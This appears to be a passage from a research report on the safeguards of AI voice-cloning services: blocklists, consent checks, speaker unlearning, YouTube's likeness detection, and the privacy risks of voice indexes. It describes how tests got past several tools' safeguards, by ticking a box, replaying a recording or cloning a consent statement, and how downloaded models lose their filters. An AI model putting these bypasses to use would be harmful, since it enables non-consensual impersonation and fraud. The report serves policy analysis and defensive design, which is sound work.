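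The 25 blocked attempts used only five voices, and the service was blocking the voices rather than the statements, so they are weaker evidence than 25 independent tests would be. 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* reported that journalists who tried harder got past the block. Both tests are from 2024, and ElevenLabs has since extended the list.

### Ticked boxes

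A list of famous voices does not protect anybody else. In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, tested six cloning tools on existing audio of one of its own employees. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concluded that four of the companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) and NBC Miami describe what each tool required:

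| Tool | What it required | The way round it |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Speechify | A ticked box or similar declaration of the right to clone the voice | Ticking the box |
| Resemble AI | A live recording instead of an uploaded file | Playing a recording from a computer |
| Descript | A recorded statement of consent | Cloning the statement with another service |

Biometric Update's *'Hi mom, it's me'* counts five tools with easily bypassed safeguards, probably because it includes Resemble AI. It also reports ElevenLabs's reply, which cited customer screening, a voice check, signed metadata in the audio and the no-go list. Because that list covers celebrities, it could have helped Consumer Reports' employee only if that person was one.

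Customer screening may also help. ElevenLabs requires contact and payment details from everyone who uses its cloning tools, which makes a fake easier to trace, though only after it has done harm. In its Senate testimony, Consumer Reports listed collecting such details among the missing precautions.

### A sentence nobody has said before

Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) offers a more demanding check. Hugging Face hosts AI models for other people to download, and it published working code for what it calls a voice consent gate:

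1. A language model writes two fresh sentences of about 20 words in total. The first gives consent and names the cloning model. The second is about an everyday subject, such as the weather, and adds a variety of vowels and consonants.
2. The speaker reads them aloud. Hugging Face recommends accepting sound only from a microphone, not an uploaded file.
3. Speech recognition turns the recording into text, and the program compares it with the sentences.
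4. If they match, the cloning model starts and copies the voice from that same recording.

An old interview will not pass the gate, because nobody in it says the new sentences. The fourth step also ensures that the person who consents is the person whose voice the model copies, so the program needs no index of voices and does not have to identify the speaker.

Hugging Face also describes a version in which the speaker consents to cloning from existing recordings. In that version, one person could read the consent sentence while the uploaded recordings were of someone else's voice. Comparing the embeddings of the two voices would prevent this, and Hugging Face mentions such a comparison as a possible addition.

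Somebody could also generate the consent sentence with a different cloning tool, as Hugging Face acknowledges. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's researchers did this with the three tools in their test that asked for a specific statement, and still got convincing fakes in 99 of 120 attempts. But a forger who can do this already has a clone that says whatever he types. The consent check can still keep him from getting a better clone or using a more convenient service.

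A strict gate would also exclude people with a good reason to clone a voice. OpenAI describes doctors who used Voice Engine to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost fluent speech to a brain tumour, using a video she had recorded for a school project. She might not have been able to read a new sentence clearly, and a dead actor can't read one at all. To allow such cases, a service would need to accept consent from a patient's representative or an actor's estate.

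### Licensed voices

Another approach is to license famous voices. ElevenLabs opened its Iconic Marketplace in November 2025. Companies can request a particular performer's voice there, and the performer or their estate decides whether to license it. Michael Caine is among the living actors who have joined.

Through a marketplace, an advertiser can lawfully license the voice it wants and pay the performer. This works best alongside a blocklist, since few companies would pay for a voice they could copy from a film clip. ElevenLabs therefore has a commercial reason, as well as a public-spirited one, to block the voices it licenses. The same incentive could leave a junior minister or a local reporter with less protection than people whose voices sell.

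### Making a model forget a voice

Speaker unlearning is meant to build the refusal into the model itself. Deleting a person's recordings from the training data isn't enough, because modern systems can copy voices they have never been trained on. Lertpetchpun and colleagues instead retrained part of StyleTTS2, a published synthesiser, so that it would produce somebody else's voice when given a sample of a listed person. Their strongest version also penalised output that was too similar to a listed voice.

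The team compared each clone with its sample and measured how well the scores separated listed people from everyone else. A separation of 1 is perfect and 0.5 means that there is none. Before retraining, both groups' clones scored 0.87 or 0.88 for likeness. The best result for each size of list was:

| People on the list | Separation | Likeness of listed people's clones | Likeness of other people's clones |
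|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| 15 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

The method works well with one person on the list but poorly with 100, when it damages everybody's clones. Moving the output away from one listed voice can also move it towards another. With 100 people on the list, a clone of one of them scored 0.91 on average against the most similar of the other 99, above the encoder's threshold for a match. The average was 0.94 with the original model, so much of the resemblance was already there before the method was applied.

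These results come from one synthesiser and a collection of audiobook readings. The team used no human listeners and did not test whether retraining the model could restore the erased voices. The people on the list had been in the training data, which made their voices harder to erase. For people who had not, separation was 0.99 with one person and 0.81 with 15. The method has not yet handled a list nearly as long as ElevenLabs's.

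Unlearning is still worth pursuing because the other safeguards depend on a company's servers. Anyone can download a cloning model such as Qwen3-TTS, run it without an account, a blocklist or a consent sentence, and remove any filter the developer put in the published code. Unlearning at least changes the model that people download, although it can't change copies they already have.

Blocklists can still stop casual misuse. If ElevenLabs had refused to copy Biden's voice in January 2024, Paul Carpenter might have found another tool, but he would have needed more time and perhaps more skill.

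### YouTube searches for copies after upload

A video platform can look for clones regardless of which software made them. YouTube's likeness detection began with faces. *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026) describes its expansion from paid creators in October 2025 to a pilot group of officials, candidates and journalists in March 2026, and then to all creators aged 18 or over in May. YouTube still calls the tool experimental, and it is not available in every country.

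People must sign up by providing a government identity document and a short video of their face, from which YouTube computes a template. The system then scans each new upload once and shows the person any likely matches. Rijo notes that it does not scan older videos. The person can ask for removal on privacy grounds, make a copyright complaint if the video reuses their own footage, or do nothing. The system sometimes flags genuine footage.

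YouTube explains in its rules for the tool that it has to detect every face in a video, including children's, to find the enrolled ones. It says it immediately discards the data on everyone else and cannot identify them. If it applied the same method to voices, it would measure millions of people who never signed up, which Illinois's biometric law might not allow.

Voice detection was only starting to arrive in late 2026. *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026) describes the speaking voice as an extra layer that makes matches more accurate, and *Made on YouTube 2026* (Stout) reported in October that YouTube would add it later in the year. If YouTube uses voices only to confirm a face match, it will miss cloned speech played over an image without a face. On 4 December, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes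 music* (Diab, 2026) announced a separate tool for singing voices. It looks for AI-generated copies of participating artists' voices, and each artist chooses whether to request removal or leave the copy up. Artists must opt in.

This goes further than the NO FAKES bill, which would require platforms to match copies of a reported file, but not the voice in it. It is unclear how much difference the tool makes. According to eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities*, YouTube described the number of removals as "very small". That could mean there are few harmful fakes, that people tolerate most of them, or that the system misses many.

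### Comparing a clip with the person it claims to be

Detection by reference starts from the claimed identity, which ordinary detectors don't use. If a leaked clip is supposed to be of a minister speaking, the software checks whether the voice differs from the one in recordings known to be hers.

This method needs only genuine speech, so it does not depend on knowing which synthesiser the forger used. In *Deepfake Audio Detection by Speaker Verification* (2022), Pianese, Cozzolino and colleagues used ordinary matching encoders, trained only on real recordings, and reported that the method remained effective across three public test sets.

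More recent cloning tools are harder to catch this way. Cloning systems are designed to produce the likeness that a reference check measures. Hong and colleagues' bank-login experiment was in effect such a check, and more than four in five clones from the most successful program passed it.

A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. It suggests that the speaker is not the minister, although a cold, a bad line or anger may also lower the score. A high score could come from a genuine recording or a good clone, so an investigator would also run an ordinary detector and check where the clip came from.

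The reference recordings have to be genuine, which becomes harder to guarantee as clones spread online. A newsroom could get them from a broadcaster's archive or from the minister's own office. But a service that promised a quick answer about any politician in an election would need a standing index of recordings of all of them, made in different settings and labelled with their sources.

### The index as a target

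Several of these safeguards depend on a store of voices or faces:

| Safeguard | When it acts | What the operator has to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Before cloning | Voices of everyone on the list |
| Ticked box | Before cloning | Nothing about the speaker |
| Consent gate | Before cloning | Nothing after the check, unless the speaker agrees |
| Unlearning | Before the model's release | Recordings of the listed people, during training |
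| YouTube's detection | After upload | Templates of everyone who enrols |
| Detection by reference | After a clip appears | Genuine recordings of the claimed speaker |

In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management admitted that hackers had stolen the fingerprints of 5.6 million people. A voice index could be stolen too, which would help forgers and let the thief find the listed people in other recordings.

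The operator could do the same, even with an index meant only to protect people from cloning, and police or an employer might ask it to.

Anyone who uploads an anonymous recording to a cloning service and is refused learns that the speaker is probably on the service's blocklist. This matters little if the list contains only a few hundred celebrities. It would matter more if the list included whistle-blowers or people hiding from a violent partner, and more still if the refusal gave the speaker's name.

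ISO/IEC 24745, an international standard on protecting biometric information, describes how to make a stolen template less useful. Nobody should be able to reconstruct the original biometric data from a template, or tell that templates in two databases belong to the same person. The operator should also be able to cancel a template and issue a new one, as a bank does with a stolen card.

The invented minister from the start of this report had the embedding (2, 1, 2). Suppose the operator has a secret rule that moves the second number to the front and reverses its sign. The index then stores (−1, 2, 2). When a new recording gives (2, 2, 1), the software applies the same rule and gets (−2, 2, 1). The two transformed embeddings still score 8/9, so matching works as before. A thief who compares the stolen template with an ordinary embedding of the new recording gets only 4/9, below the threshold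 of 0.7. After a theft, the operator changes the rule and recomputes every template.

There are only 48 such rules for three numbers, so a thief could try them all. An embedding with 256 numbers has far too many rules to try, but shuffling is still weak protection because anyone who obtains the rule can undo it. Stronger systems use encryption that lets software calculate a score without decrypting the numbers.

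Template protection helps famous people least. Even if an operator replaces a president's template, a thief can compute a new embedding from any broadcast, because the president's voice hasn't changed. It gives more protection to people with little speech online. It doesn't stop the operator from searching the index.

### Who is on the list, and who put them there

A company can choose the names itself, as ElevenLabs does. This protects people who have never heard of the service, and the protection can start the same day. But the company measures people's voices without asking them, which European and Illinois laws make difficult, and its choices may be uneven. In 2024, for example, ElevenLabs protected the leader of Britain's opposition but not the president of France.

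Letting people enrol themselves, as YouTube does, solves the consent problem and opens the list to people who aren't famous. But it leaves out anyone who doesn't know about it or doesn't want to hand over an identity document. The document is hard to avoid, because without it an impostor could enrol somebody else's voice and then block that person's recordings or track them.

An index could also include everyone in a public role, such as all registered candidates, unless they object. Anyone could then check whether it was complete without relying on a company's judgment of who is prominent. However, some candidates would not want a voiceprint on file, and every election would add more names.

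If a service published its list, people could see whether they were protected and complain about omissions, but forgers would see whose voices were still available. YouTube would not tell Axios who was in its pilot for politicians and journalists, even when asked specifically about Donald Trump (*YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists*, 2026).

### What the index keeps, and what it tells people

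An operator that keeps recordings can recompute every template when it changes encoders and have a person listen to doubtful matches. Keeping only embeddings is less useful to a forger, but the operator has to collect the speech again if it changes encoders. Protected templates are the safest against theft but the hardest to inspect when something goes wrong.

Under the most restrictive policy, the operator runs its own comparisons against the blocklist and lets nobody else search it. YouTube lets enrolled people see matches for themselves, which gives them control without letting strangers look them up. When several people have enrolled through one channel, it also shows each person's full legal name to others with access to the channel's review list, which a performer with a stage name might dislike. Newsrooms, archives and fraud investigators would benefit from being able to check clips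 of other people. Each new group of users makes misuse more likely, though an operator could require them to state a reason and could log their searches.

Opening the index to everyone would help small newspapers and foreign reporters, whom a system of approved users might exclude. It would also give stalkers and hostile governments a way to identify voices.

The index can return a yes or no to a question about one named person, which tells the user little else. A list of the closest names is more useful to an archivist but more dangerous for an anonymous speaker. A match score lets an expert treat a borderline match differently from a strong one, but *Scores Know Bob's Voice* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that revealing scores can help an outsider imitate an enrolled voice.

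### Appeals, deletion and audit

Since August 2026 a likeness claim on YouTube can block a video completely. Rijo (2026), in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*, lists the grounds on which an uploader can dispute one:

- the person gave documented consent
- the video is parody, satire or in the public interest
- the recording is real and unaltered
- the person's face or voice does not appear in it

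YouTube also planned to tell uploaders both who had filed the claim and whose likeness it concerned. These may be different people because an agent can act for a performer. A claim doesn't count as a strike against the channel. But the announcement set no deadline for reviewing disputes, and YouTube did not disclose how often disputes succeed.

A customer refused because he sounds like a film star could appeal with a live recording that proves the voice is his own. Refusing him seems unfair, but an advertiser could hire him because his clone sounds like the star, as Ford's agency hired a singer to imitate Bette Midler. The star may also need an exception to the blocklist, for example to have an audiobook narrated in her own cloned voice.

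YouTube keeps a person's face video, legal name and template for up to three years after they last sign in, and deletes them if they turn the feature off. Prompt deletion lets people change their minds and leaves less data to steal, though an operator might want to keep some records longer to settle a dispute or investigate abuse. Deleting someone's data from a blocklist also removes their protection, so a person cannot both have their data deleted and stay protected by the list.

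Outsiders can audit a blocklist by trying to clone people's voices, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate did. This shows which of those voices got through, but not how many honest customers the service refuses. An auditor with inside access could measure both, and could check who had searched the index and whether deleted entries were gone. Publishing the details would let more people check the results, but it would also help forgers look for weak points. A private inspection would avoid that, but the public would have to trust the auditor.

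### Parody and journalism

A service checks its blocklist when a customer uploads a voice, usually before it has seen a script. The check can't separate satirists from fraudsters, because both upload the same sample. Refusing everyone is simple and quick, and it leaves users little room to argue for an exception. A service could allow satire by approving particular users or reviewing their scripts, but it would then be deciding which jokes about a politician were acceptable.

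A platform that reviews a published video can take its context into account. YouTube considers whether a video is parody or satire, so a removal request doesn't always succeed. This leaves room for comedy, though a harmful fake may spread during the review. Labelling a clone as AI-generated is not enough to keep it up, because YouTube's rules, like the NO FAKES bill, treat permission as a separate matter.

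Journalists may also need to clone voices. The reporters who tested bank logins copied their own voices, which any consent check would allow, but the researchers who tested the blocklists had to copy politicians' voices without permission. An exemption for vetted researchers would let such tests continue, though the company being tested would probably do the vetting.

A newsroom may also publish a genuine recording that a politician wants to suppress. The politician could claim that it is a clone, and a platform that blocks first and reviews later would take it down. YouTube's category for unaltered recordings gives the newsroom grounds to object, but without a deadline for review the clip could stay blocked until after the vote. Reviewing first would keep real recordings up, but fakes would also stay up during the review.
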